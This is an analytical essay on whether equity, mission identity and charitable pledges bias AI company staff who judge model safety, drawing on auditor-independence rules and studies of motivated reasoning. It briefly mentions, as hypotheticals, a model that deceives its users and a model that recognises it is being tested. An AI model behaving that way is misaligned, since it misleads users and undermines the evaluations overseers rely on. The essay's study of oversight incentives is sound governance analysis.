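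OpenAI's staff have large holdings too. In October 2025, when the company was still private, Reuters reported that current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Staff of a private company can usually sell only when it arranges a sale, so their wealth depends on the company for longer. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent, Alphabet, which trade every day. The value of those shares depends on advertising and cloud computing as well as on AI models, so one delayed model should affect the staff's wealth less.

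### When shares favour release

Shares can encourage both release and caution. Suppose an employee's verdict decides whether her company releases a model now or spends several more months on it. In this invented example, the delay would cut the share price by 2 per cent. Releasing now might lead to a serious incident that would cut the price by 30 per cent, and the extra work would remove that risk. If she considers only her shares, she does better on average by releasing now when the chance of an incident is below 2/30, or about 6.7 per cent, and by delaying when it is higher.

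Suppose she holds $10 million in shares and puts the chance of an incident at 3 per cent. Delay would cost her $200,000. An incident would cost her $3 million, so release would cost her $90,000 on average, which is $110,000 less than delay. If the chance were 10 per cent, release would cost her $300,000 on average, which is more than delay. The break-even chance is 6.7 per cent whether she holds $10 million or $10,000 in shares, but she has more to gain or lose with the larger holding.

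The break-even chance is sensitive to the other assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Shares favour release if the chance of an incident is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 6.7% |
| The extra work would only halve the chance of an incident | 13.3% |
| She sells 45% of her shares before the incident comes to light | 12.1% |
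| The incident cuts the share price by 5% | 40% |
| The incident makes the shares worthless | 2% |
| The incident never affects the share price | Any chance at all |

The row about selling early reflects how much stock Anthropic's ordinary employees may sell once the company has reported its 2026 results, which is 45 per cent of their holdings. Staff who can sell before trouble appears have less reason to prevent it. Limits on selling therefore make staff somewhat more careful about harm that takes time to appear, but also stop them from getting rid of the conflict of interest.

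The last two rows matter most for catastrophic risk. An employee can't lose more than the full value of her shares, even if an incident would kill millions of people and destroy the company. At a 1 per cent chance of such an incident, release would still be better for her financially, because her expected loss would be 1 per cent of her holding, while delay would cost her 2 per cent for certain. Her shares would give her no reason for caution if the harm didn't affect the share price. That could happen if someone used the model to help make a weapon and investigators never traced the help, or if several companies' models contributed and investors blamed none of them.

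The delay and the incident would probably both have smaller effects on Alphabet's share price. If the delay lowered it by 0.2 per cent and the incident by 3 per cent, the break-even chance would still be 6.7 per cent, but someone at Google DeepMind with $10 million in shares would be comparing a $20,000 loss from the delay with an expected loss of $9,000 from an incident. An incident could also damage trust in Google's other products, which would lower the share price further and reduce the break-even chance. A diversified parent company might therefore give its AI staff a weaker financial motive overall, but slightly more reason for caution.

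Shares reward whatever is good for the company, which includes avoiding scandals that investors would notice, so they don't always reward approval. But the public's interest can differ from the company's, especially when other people would bear the damage. The SEC's chief accountant made a related point about tax fees. He thought that sharing the client's risk of a later challenge brought the auditor closer to the client and made her less independent.

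### Wanting a release and believing it is safe

The example assumes that the employee's estimate of the risk is correct. It explains why she might want to release the model but gives her no reason to misjudge the risk. If the true chance is 10 per cent and she convinces herself it is 3 per cent, she will choose to release the model and be $100,000 worse off, on average, than if she had chosen to delay it. Someone who cared only about the value of her shares would want an accurate estimate, even if the risk was high.

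The example describes a motive to decide in favour of release. This may lead staff to accept risks that the public would reject, but that is a high tolerance for risk, not a bias. Her shares would bias her only if they gave her a motive to believe that the model is safe. They could do so because the belief lets her enjoy her wealth with a clear conscience. It also makes her more convincing when she argues that the model is safe, and her shares gain if investors and regulators think so, whether or not it is.

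Regulators don't try to separate the two motives. The SEC's *Final Rule* on auditor independence describes independence as "a mental state of objectivity and lack of bias", but acknowledges that others can generally judge a mental state only from external facts. A ban on shares removes both motives, so the SEC doesn't need to know which one an auditor has. Finding out whether AI company staff are biased does depend on telling the motives apart, which requires looking at what shareholders believe.

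In a laboratory experiment reported in *Wishful Thinking*, Guy Mayraz (2011) showed people a chart of past prices and asked them to predict a later one. He paid them for accuracy, and also gave them a sum that rose with the later price for some and fell with it for others. Those who stood to gain from a high price made significantly higher predictions, even though their predictions couldn't affect the price and they had no client to please. This arrangement is closer to owning shares than anything Moore and colleagues tested, and the result suggests that a financial stake can shift belief even when no employer is involved. However, the sums were small and the task took minutes, so the experiment was very different from a career at an AI company.

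From 2005, Google ran internal prediction markets in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product would launch on time, and could win prizes for doing well. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) found that the market prices overstated the chances of outcomes that would be good for Google. New hires tended to bet on the optimistic side, and the bias was stronger when Google's share price was rising.

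The link between optimism and the share price could arise because owning shares makes people hopeful about their company. It could arise just as well because a rising price is good news and puts people in a good mood. The greater optimism of new hires is harder to explain by wealth, because Google's early employees had generally made far more from their shares. Perhaps newcomers had seen fewer products finish late, or had joined because they thought highly of the company. The study can't isolate the effect of shares, since it had no comparable group of Google staff without them.

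Optimism at Google also faded with practice. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that experienced and successful traders bet against this optimism, and that the markets' errors generally shrank over time. Across Google and two other firms, the markets still forecast better than the firms' own experts. Employees with a stake in the outcome can evidently make useful forecasts if they regularly find out whether they were right, but AI company staff don't get that regular feedback on the gravest risks.

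Employees also invest their retirement savings in their employers' shares. Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, studied how US employees invested the part of their workplace pension contributions that they controlled. They put about 10 per cent of this money into their employer's shares where those shares had performed worst over the previous ten years, and about 40 per cent where they had performed best. Their choices did not predict the shares' later performance.

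These employees risked their own savings, so their confidence in the company was probably sincere. Their mistake was to treat past success as a guide to the future, which people at an AI company might also do. The average Anthropic option lets its owner buy a share for $2.91, and shares sold for $83 at the offering. An employee who has seen that gain may come to trust the company's judgment in general. But an employee could also expect the shares to do well because the models are powerful, and worry about the models' safety for the same reason.

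### Whether a larger holding means more bias

If shares do shift belief, the shift need not grow in proportion to their value. The doctors DeJong and colleagues studied prescribed more of the promoted drugs after meals worth less than $20 on average, and the mean holding at Anthropic is worth about two million times as much. If bias grew in proportion to money, hardly anyone at the company could reach an unwelcome conclusion about a model, but some of its staff plainly do.

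A meal and a shareholding may influence people in different ways. A doctor who accepts lunch may feel grateful to the sales representative, or may just remember the drug. Neither effect requires much money, and neither would necessarily be stronger if the lunch cost ten times more. The meal studies give a reason not to dismiss small interests, and SEC staff also take such interests seriously. Their *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* covers gifts and entertainment from clients. But the meal studies can't show how $10 million in shares would affect someone's judgment.

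The proportion of a person's wealth at stake may matter more than the amount. If a delay cut the share price by 2 per cent, an employee with $400,000 and a colleague with $40 million, both entirely in company shares, would each lose 2 per cent of what they own. The richer one might mind less, because she could still live very comfortably. A manager with $40 million in a broad index fund and none in the company would not have this motive to avoid a delay. How concentrated the staff's wealth is, and how soon they can move it into other investments, could therefore be more informative than the total of $232 billion.

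Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares no longer needs her salary and can risk annoying her manager. Shares that she would lose if she left make her less independent, although Jacob Coxon forfeited equity when he resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026. Dario Amodei has worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the company's safety mission, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

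No study has compared the safety judgments of AI staff who hold a lot of equity with those of colleagues who hold little. A company could attempt this, since it knows what each employee owns and could ask all of them to estimate the same risks in private. Employees with more shares are usually more senior and joined earlier, so a difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to the shares, but finding no difference would be reassuring.

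### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Companies could avoid part of the problem by not giving shares to the people who assess risk. Adam Scholl proposed this in a 2024 forum post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. He pointed out that nearly all AI company staff, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. The people whose job is to warn of danger therefore stand to lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl thought paying them in cash would be a simple fix.

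Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, favoured cash but replied with the strongest objection to it that he knew of. If an evaluator owns as many shares as her colleagues, a warning from her is a statement against interest. It costs her money, so others have more reason to believe it. Her colleagues would also see her as one of them rather than as a member of a rival safety faction, so they might be readier to accept a verdict that hurts the company. Greenblatt said a key question was how much of the problem is evaluators failing to warn and how much is companies ignoring their warnings.

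Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash object to 9 of the dangerous models and mistakenly object to 9 safe ones. Evaluators paid in equity object to 5 of the dangerous models and 1 safe one. The equity group's warnings are right five times out of six, compared with half the time for the cash group, so each one deserves more weight. But the equity group lets through five dangerous models, and the cash group only one. If managers act on every warning, cash is clearly better. If they ignore half the cash group's warnings and none of the equity group's, equity is slightly better.

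One commenter objected to the idea that evaluators should have to give something up for their warnings to count. The commenter argued that evaluators should estimate the risk as objectively as they can, and the company should then respond as it has already said it would at that level of risk. In this view, if the outcome depends on how loyal an evaluator seems or how much she is giving up, the company's risk management is already broken. Greenblatt agreed with the ideal but didn't expect companies to meet it, and he thought it somewhat tricky to decide the right responses in advance.

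Colleagues may well listen more readily to an evaluator who is one of their own, but feeling that she is on the company's side may also make her less likely to reach an unwelcome verdict, a risk the objection leaves out. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment leaned towards their own side even when they were paid a flat fee.

Other commenters asked whether companies could afford the change. One estimated that mid-level engineers at the large companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, and that replacing the equity of a thousand of them with cash would cost around $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. At the same rates, replacing the equity of fifty evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. The company would have to define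 who counts as an evaluator, which is hard when many employees contribute to the decision. Some people might also avoid the job if it meant giving up shares.

The replies suggested several more ambitious schemes. One was to remove equity from all technical and policy staff, so that more people could look at the risks without a financial stake. Another was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought enormous benefits to the world. A third was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then give them a large prize, but this would exclude anyone who needs an income, and people who work unpaid often get something from someone else. One commenter feared that cash would leave evaluators with no stake in the future, and suggested making those who control or finance AI development personally liable for harm, as some bankers once were for the losses of failed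 banks. In the earlier example, such liability would help with the harm that is not reflected in the value of shares, because a person could then lose more than her holding is worth.

Anthropic already accepts that some of the people who judge it should have no financial stake in it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose most of the company's directors, as "financially disinterested trustees". But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees, who have an enormous stake, can together overrule the trust.

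The stock market listing makes Scholl's proposal easier to carry out because the shares now have a public price. Once the limits on selling expire, Anthropic could require its evaluators to exchange their shares for a broad index fund, much as an auditor must sell inherited shares in a client. The evaluators would keep their wealth but lose most of their financial motive to favor the company. This seems better than letting them keep the shares, because a warning can't persuade anyone if the evaluator never gives it, and companies can make warnings effective in other ways, such as publishing them.

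An evaluator without shares would still have colleagues who own them. If her warning cut the share price by 2 per cent, those colleagues would together lose about $4.6 billion, based on the offer price, and she would have to keep working with them.

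## Belief in the company's mission

Some of those colleagues would dislike a delay even if nobody owned shares. They joined because they think the world will be safer if their company builds the most powerful AI before a less careful one does. An employee has a mission identity when she sees her company's purpose as part of who she is. She then feels a setback for the mission as her own failure and takes criticism of the mission personally.

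Mission identity is different from loyalty to colleagues and from owning shares, although the same person may have all three. If a company announced that it no longer cared about safety, an employee who mainly liked her team might stay, and one who mainly wanted money would react according to the share price, but one with a mission identity would have lost her reason for working there.

An auditor is unlikely to think that her client's profits protect humanity. At Anthropic, that kind of belief goes back to the company's founding. Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders did so primarily because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a movement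 that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good.

Even in Anthropic's early days, not everyone had joined for the same reason. Ivan Vendrov started working there in late 2022, when its office held about forty people. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on.

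### Why believers might look harder for danger

People who took a job because they fear AI should want to know when a model is dangerous, so their motivated reasoning could favour bad news. Someone who has warned about AI for years may partly welcome an alarming test result, because it suggests that she was right. She might accept that result quickly but have a reassuring one rechecked. If so, her identification with the mission would counteract the financial incentive from her shares, and could even bias her towards judging a model dangerous.

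A safety researcher's colleagues may also respect her for finding a problem. It is what she joined the company to do, and she may be able to publish a paper about it, whereas an auditor who finds a problem has bad news for her client. Vendrov, who is critical of Anthropic, remembers its leaders as very responsive to criticism. He also remembers a co-founder objecting after the company brought in a sushi chef, because staff weren't there to get rich. Those values give an employee some protection if her warning costs the company money.

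Whether belief in the mission protects an employee from bias probably depends on what she finds. If she discovers that a model deceives its users and her colleagues fix it, the episode confirms her belief that the company is more careful than its competitors. If she concludes that the company can't make its next model safe and should stop, her conclusion threatens the mission as well as the revenue. Employees who are eager to find fixable problems may still resist concluding that the company should stop.

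### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in October 2026 in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. The exchange followed the leak of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Calvin listed nine of the company's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them. For example, Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and it had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. It had also said, after the White House accord on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place".

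Amodei replied that much of this followed from a strategy he calls the "race to the top". By his account, Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and succeed, which raises the standard for the whole industry. He wrote that this pressure is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that the strategy works only at the frontier, which is a stronger claim. If that were true, almost any delay that loses the company its lead would look like a mistake, whereas if being at the frontier merely helps, the company can give up some of its position for a large enough safety gain.

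The strategy rests on the belief that developers can change how risky AI is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the chance is fixed, as in a roll of the dice. If he is right, it matters a great deal which of the several companies able to build powerful AI leads. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success helps a company influence policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

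Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, thinks the same reasoning weakens caution. He led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He still believes that the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he worries that anyone who expects Anthropic to do more good than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. It disturbed him that the company needed such a strong case before it would risk falling behind.

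Belief in the company's mission could affect a safety verdict. In a hypothetical case, an employee thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent if her company leads the field and 12 per cent if a rival does. She also thinks that delaying a model by six months would make the rival 20 percentage points more likely to lead. By her estimates, the delay would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe (20 per cent of the 2-point difference). If extra safety work during the delay would remove only 0.3 points, she should recommend release.

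Her reasoning is sound if her estimates are right. But if the rival is only slightly worse than her own company, with a 10.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the delay adds only 0.1 points to the risk and she should recommend it. Her verdict therefore depends on how much more responsible she thinks her company is than its rivals. Nobody can measure that difference, and it is flattering to believe that one's own employer is more responsible. An auditor's opinion on a client's accounts, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether the client's rivals would run their businesses less honestly.

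The example also shows why bias from identifying with the mission could be harder to resist than bias from money. An auditor tempted to approve doubtful accounts can remember her duty to investors, but an AI company employee who considers her duty to humanity may find that it also favours release. She then has a moral reason to favour release as well as a financial one, her shares, so thinking harder may only make her more confident.

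Amodei's best evidence against this worry is a list of nine decisions that lost Anthropic money or market position. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Before June it gave access to just a few organisations, for defensive security work. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. He also mentions strict filters on biology questions and the company's support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular.

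Mowshowitz agrees that the company gave up a lot by making these decisions, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The Mythos delay is the most informative because it used up some of the lead that the strategy is supposed to protect. It shows that the company will sometimes accept such a loss when it is ahead. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do after its rivals had caught up, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it most needs one.

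### Admitting that AI is dangerous

Employees of AI companies often say in public that AI could be catastrophic, but this doesn't show that they are unbiased about safety. An employee whose company exists to make AI less dangerous can admit that AI in general is dangerous without threatening her job, and the admission may even make her work seem more important. She has more reason to protect the belief that her own company should be building AI.

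Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that company leaders acknowledge a sizeable chance of AI destroying humanity. He says they justify building it by arguing that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than the competition. Soares doesn't claim to know whether that is morally acceptable, but he argues that people who take on this responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that force them to race.

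According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Each change made it easier for the company to follow its commercial interest. This resembles the gradual slide that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called moral seduction, but Anthropic could also have changed its view because of what it learned. Amodei says he repeatedly learned from experience how much more influence a company has at the frontier. Zarkesh isn't neutral either, since he gave up a job and has reason to believe he was right to leave.

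Proposals that would slow every company at once offer one way to tell the explanations apart. Someone who supports racing only because rivals race should welcome them, since her company could be more careful without falling behind. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, and he says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But Calvin complained that Anthropic's draft bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, urges staff to ask why Anthropic consistently opposes regulation that would slow everyone down.

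Support for a general slowdown is also weaker evidence of genuine concern when it comes from the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't rule out that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed the slowdown. A slowdown that kept the companies in their existing order would suit the leader as well as the public. A unilateral pause would be a clearer sign of concern, but Anthropic has offered only a small step. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

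Calvin suggested a different test of the staff. According to a rather dramatic paraphrase on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*, 2026), he says that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have taken them as proof of greed. This is a guess, but a company could check it. It could give staff the same test results, tell half that the model is their own company's and half that it is a rival's, and ask how risky it is. If the first group gave lower estimates, knowledge of the technology couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would have the same results. Some of the difference might reflect reasonable trust in their own company's safeguards, so the results would have to describe the safeguards too.

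These disputes are mostly about company strategy, and many safety judgments are narrower. Someone who tests whether a filter blocks questions about nerve agents can do it well whatever she thinks of the race. Her belief that her company should stay ahead matters more when she decides whether a remaining risk is small enough to accept, or whether three more months of testing are worth the delay.

### Auditors who identify with a client

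Auditors don't usually see a client's business as a cause, but some identify with a client. Bamber and Iyer surveyed about 250 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (2007). Those who identified more closely with a client were more likely to accept its preferred position in an accounting disagreement. Experienced auditors, and those who identified strongly with their profession, were less likely to do so. The survey can't establish that identification caused the deference, because auditors who already agreed with a client may have come to identify with it.

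In experiments reported in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience on Auditor Judgments*, Bauer (2015) varied how strongly auditors identified with a client and whether they were prompted to think of themselves as members of a profession. Stronger identification made them agree more with the client, and the professional prompt reduced this effect. The auditors had no reason to think the client's work was vital to the world, so the result suggests that even a mild attachment can affect judgment. It doesn't show that a stronger attachment would have a proportionally larger effect.

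For AI safety staff, the nearest thing to a profession is the wider community of AI safety researchers. It can't revoke anyone's licence, but its members read one another's work and notice bad arguments. Nolan reports that some prominent members broke with Anthropic before its stock market listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An employee who used to identify with both the company and the community may now have to choose between them. If she comes to see outside critics as opponents, she loses the second loyalty, to a profession, that seems to have helped Bauer's auditors.

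Research on employees in general finds that attachment to an organisation can also encourage deliberate wrongdoing on its behalf. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two studies that surveyed employees about whether they would do things like misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. Those who identified strongly with the organisation were more willing to do so, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The surveys measured only what people said they would do. Because they concern deliberate misreporting, they offer little support for the claim that devoted employees come to believe false things, but they do count against the idea that devoted employees are always the most honest.

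Vendrov describes an experience closer to bias. A few weeks into the job, he doubted that Anthropic's approach to making AI safe would work on more powerful models. But his colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win the arguments, so he told himself to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts. In a second essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) argues that people at the company want to be seen as good by themselves, by one another and by thinkers they admire. He accepts that many of them sincerely try to do good and that the company has made serious sacrifices. His memories are three years old and come from a junior role, and his doubts may have been wrong. Still, he gave them up without answering them, as one would expect if belonging to a group affects belief.

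A shared outlook can also make colleagues poor checks on one another. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how Amodei leads his staff through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. The Post article credits him with establishing a "constellation of beliefs" at Anthropic. If ten employees have formed their views of the AI race from the same essays, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among ten people who formed their views separately.

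### Shares promised to charity

Many people at Anthropic plan to give away much of their wealth, which seems to weaken the case that shares bias them. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story, the seven founders' promise to donate 80 per cent of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price. That implies their equity was worth $140 billion, so they would keep $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. The pledge greatly reduces what they stand to lose from a delay, but they would still keep far more than nearly anyone else at the company owns.

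Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a reason to favour release. If the share price goes up, someone who wants to fund malaria treatment can fund more of it. This charitable motive may be harder to guard against than the selfish one it replaces, since people who are suspicious of their own greed have less reason to be suspicious of their generosity.

Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity. According to one employee, it adds three shares for each share given by relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one for each share given by those who joined later, on up to a quarter. Consider an early employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half. The company adds $15 million, so $20 million for charity and $5 million of her own now depend on the share price. If a delay cut the price by 2 per cent, she would lose $100,000 and her charities would lose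 $400,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost $200,000 and the charities nothing. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, the pledge gives her more reason to avoid a delay.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). In the discussion that followed, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He distinguished the bias it could cause in someone's beliefs from the simpler problem that a shareholder may want something other than what is best for the world. He thought refusing the equity would go far towards solving both problems.

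He decided to accept it for now, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly for reasons such as security, freedom and helping his family. He planned to keep thinking about it and said he might give up the shares later. But by then he will have spent months or years inside the company, with its colleagues and its view of the race, and if the job changes his judgment, it may also change his view of whether he needs to sell.

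An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of his equity took a different view in the same discussion. He accepted that pledged money is still a source of bias, but thought his shares added very little to his own bias. His colleagues hold vastly more equity than he does and would give to similar causes, so he would have nearly as strong a charitable reason to want the company to succeed if he owned nothing. He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his views far more. He said he didn't notice his shares influencing him at all when he argued for things that would cost Anthropic money.

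Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Moore and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the buyers' agents hardly noticed how far their role had shifted their estimates. The employee had anticipated the objection and gave other reasons, including how easily he had decided to donate. His point about colleagues' donations is also a problem for Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash. An evaluator without shares who hopes Anthropic's money will do enormous good still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

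A promise to give shares away therefore changes the conflict of interest without removing it. Selling the shares would do more, because once a charity has sold them and holds the proceeds in cash or a broad index fund, a safety verdict can no longer affect the gift's value. Many Anthropic employees face limits on selling that also apply to gifts, so for now the wealth they have pledged still depends on the company's value.

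### A growing workforce

A smaller share of Anthropic's staff may identify with its mission than in the past. The company has grown from the forty or so people in Vendrov's office to 5,300. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there about nine months. If he is roughly right, half the staff joined in 2026, when the company was already famous and close to going public.

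Amodei worried that people were joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Interviewers began asking candidates what they would do if the company's stock fell to zero (Fore, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The question can't do much to exclude people who want the money, because they can guess the right answer. It is better at selecting people who can explain convincingly why Anthropic should exist, and those people are the most likely to feel that a delay would harm the world.

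Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei also asks new hires to explain their decision to the rival companies they turned down. This may push rivals to take safety more seriously, as the race to the top should. It also means a new employee begins by defending her choice of company to outsiders. Someone who has told three other companies that Anthropic is the responsible one could find it awkward to change her mind.

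A workforce with less belief in the mission wouldn't necessarily judge safety better. New staff who joined for the technology or the pay have less reason to think that Anthropic must win, but they also have less reason to look for danger, and they still have a financial reason to favor release because they own shares. The effect on safety verdicts depends on who makes them. If the early staff still run the tests and approve the models, hiring several thousand engineers and salespeople may change little, except that a researcher who wants a delay will have to explain it to many more colleagues who never worried about AI.

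## Technical expertise as protection or as a means of self-persuasion

A researcher who asks those colleagues for a delay probably understands the model better than they do, and far better than almost anyone outside the company. This may be the most natural reason to let AI company staff judge their own models. Someone who knows a system well should be hard to fool about it, and may also be less likely to fool herself.

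Auditors and doctors are experts too, yet the experienced auditors in Moore and colleagues' study still leaned towards whoever they were told had hired them. If expertise protects AI staff better, the reason must be something particular to their expertise. Auditors examine accounts that someone else prepared, and doctors prescribe drugs that someone else developed, but many of the people who test a frontier model helped to build it or work beside people who did. They also see evidence that outsiders don't, such as how earlier versions of the model behaved. Auditors see private records too, but another accountant with the same records could check their conclusions against shared rules. AI safety has few agreed tests, so employees' private knowledge makes their verdicts better informed but also harder to contradict.

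### Three effects of expertise

Expertise can reduce random error, but it can also make people better at defending an answer they prefer, and it can come with attachment to their own work. Only the reduction in random error clearly improves a safety verdict.

Suppose the true chance that someone will seriously misuse a model is 5 per cent. Outsiders' estimates centre on 5 per cent, with a typical scatter of 3 percentage points. Employees know more, so their estimates have a typical scatter of only 1 point, but they centre on 3 per cent because the employees are biased. The typical error of a single estimate is the square root of the bias squared plus the scatter squared, which is 3 points for an outsider and √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points, for an employee. A reader who could ask only one person should therefore ask the employee, despite her bias.

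The answer changes with more people. If nine outsiders make independent estimates, the typical error of their average falls to 1 point. The average of nine employees' estimates is still off by about 2 points, because they share a bias that asking more of the company's own experts can't remove. Real outsiders would gain less from averaging than this, since many rely on the same system card and may make the same mistakes.

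Skill at defending an answer could make the bias larger. An AI researcher knows many good reasons to distrust a test result. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, the instructions may have been unrealistic, or the grading software may have made mistakes. A novice who doesn't know these reasons has to accept an alarming result. If the researcher looks for flaws only when a result alarms her, her knowledge gives her more ways to explain it away, and each objection may be technically sound.

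Attachment is different because it depends on what someone has made, not how much she knows. An engineer who has spent a year designing a filter would like it to work, whatever her shares are worth. A colleague who knows as much about filters but worked on something else has less reason to defend this one. Companies can therefore reduce attachment without losing expertise, by having people test safeguards they didn't build.

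### Skill with numbers and political bias

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether skill protects people from bias. They measured the numeracy of 1,111 US adults, which is their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw results from an invented study and was asked what the results showed. For some, the study was about whether a new cream helped people with a skin rash. One version used the numbers below, which Yu and Opfer (2024) reproduce in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. Participants did not see the percentages.

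| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People who used the cream were less likely to improve than people who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is by far the biggest number. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the cream helped but looked harmful.

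Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of gun control. The rows divided cities by whether they had banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns by whether crime had fallen or risen. The researchers again swapped the headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes suited liberals and sometimes conservatives.

Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. In the gun control versions, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was politically welcome. When the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, highly numerate liberal Democrats were an estimated 32 percentage points more likely to get it right than less numerate ones. When the correct answer was the opposite, their advantage was 11 points, which could have been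 chance. Among conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when the answer was welcome and 3 when it was unwelcome.

As a result, political bias was larger among the more skilled. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people accepted the obvious answer when they liked it and did the arithmetic only when they didn't. In this account, people use their skill to correct only unwelcome mistakes, and it doesn't make anyone's answers worse.

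Attempts to replicate the finding have mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team in Australia that reproduced it, six that did not, and three with mixed results. One of the mixed results comes from a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), which had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

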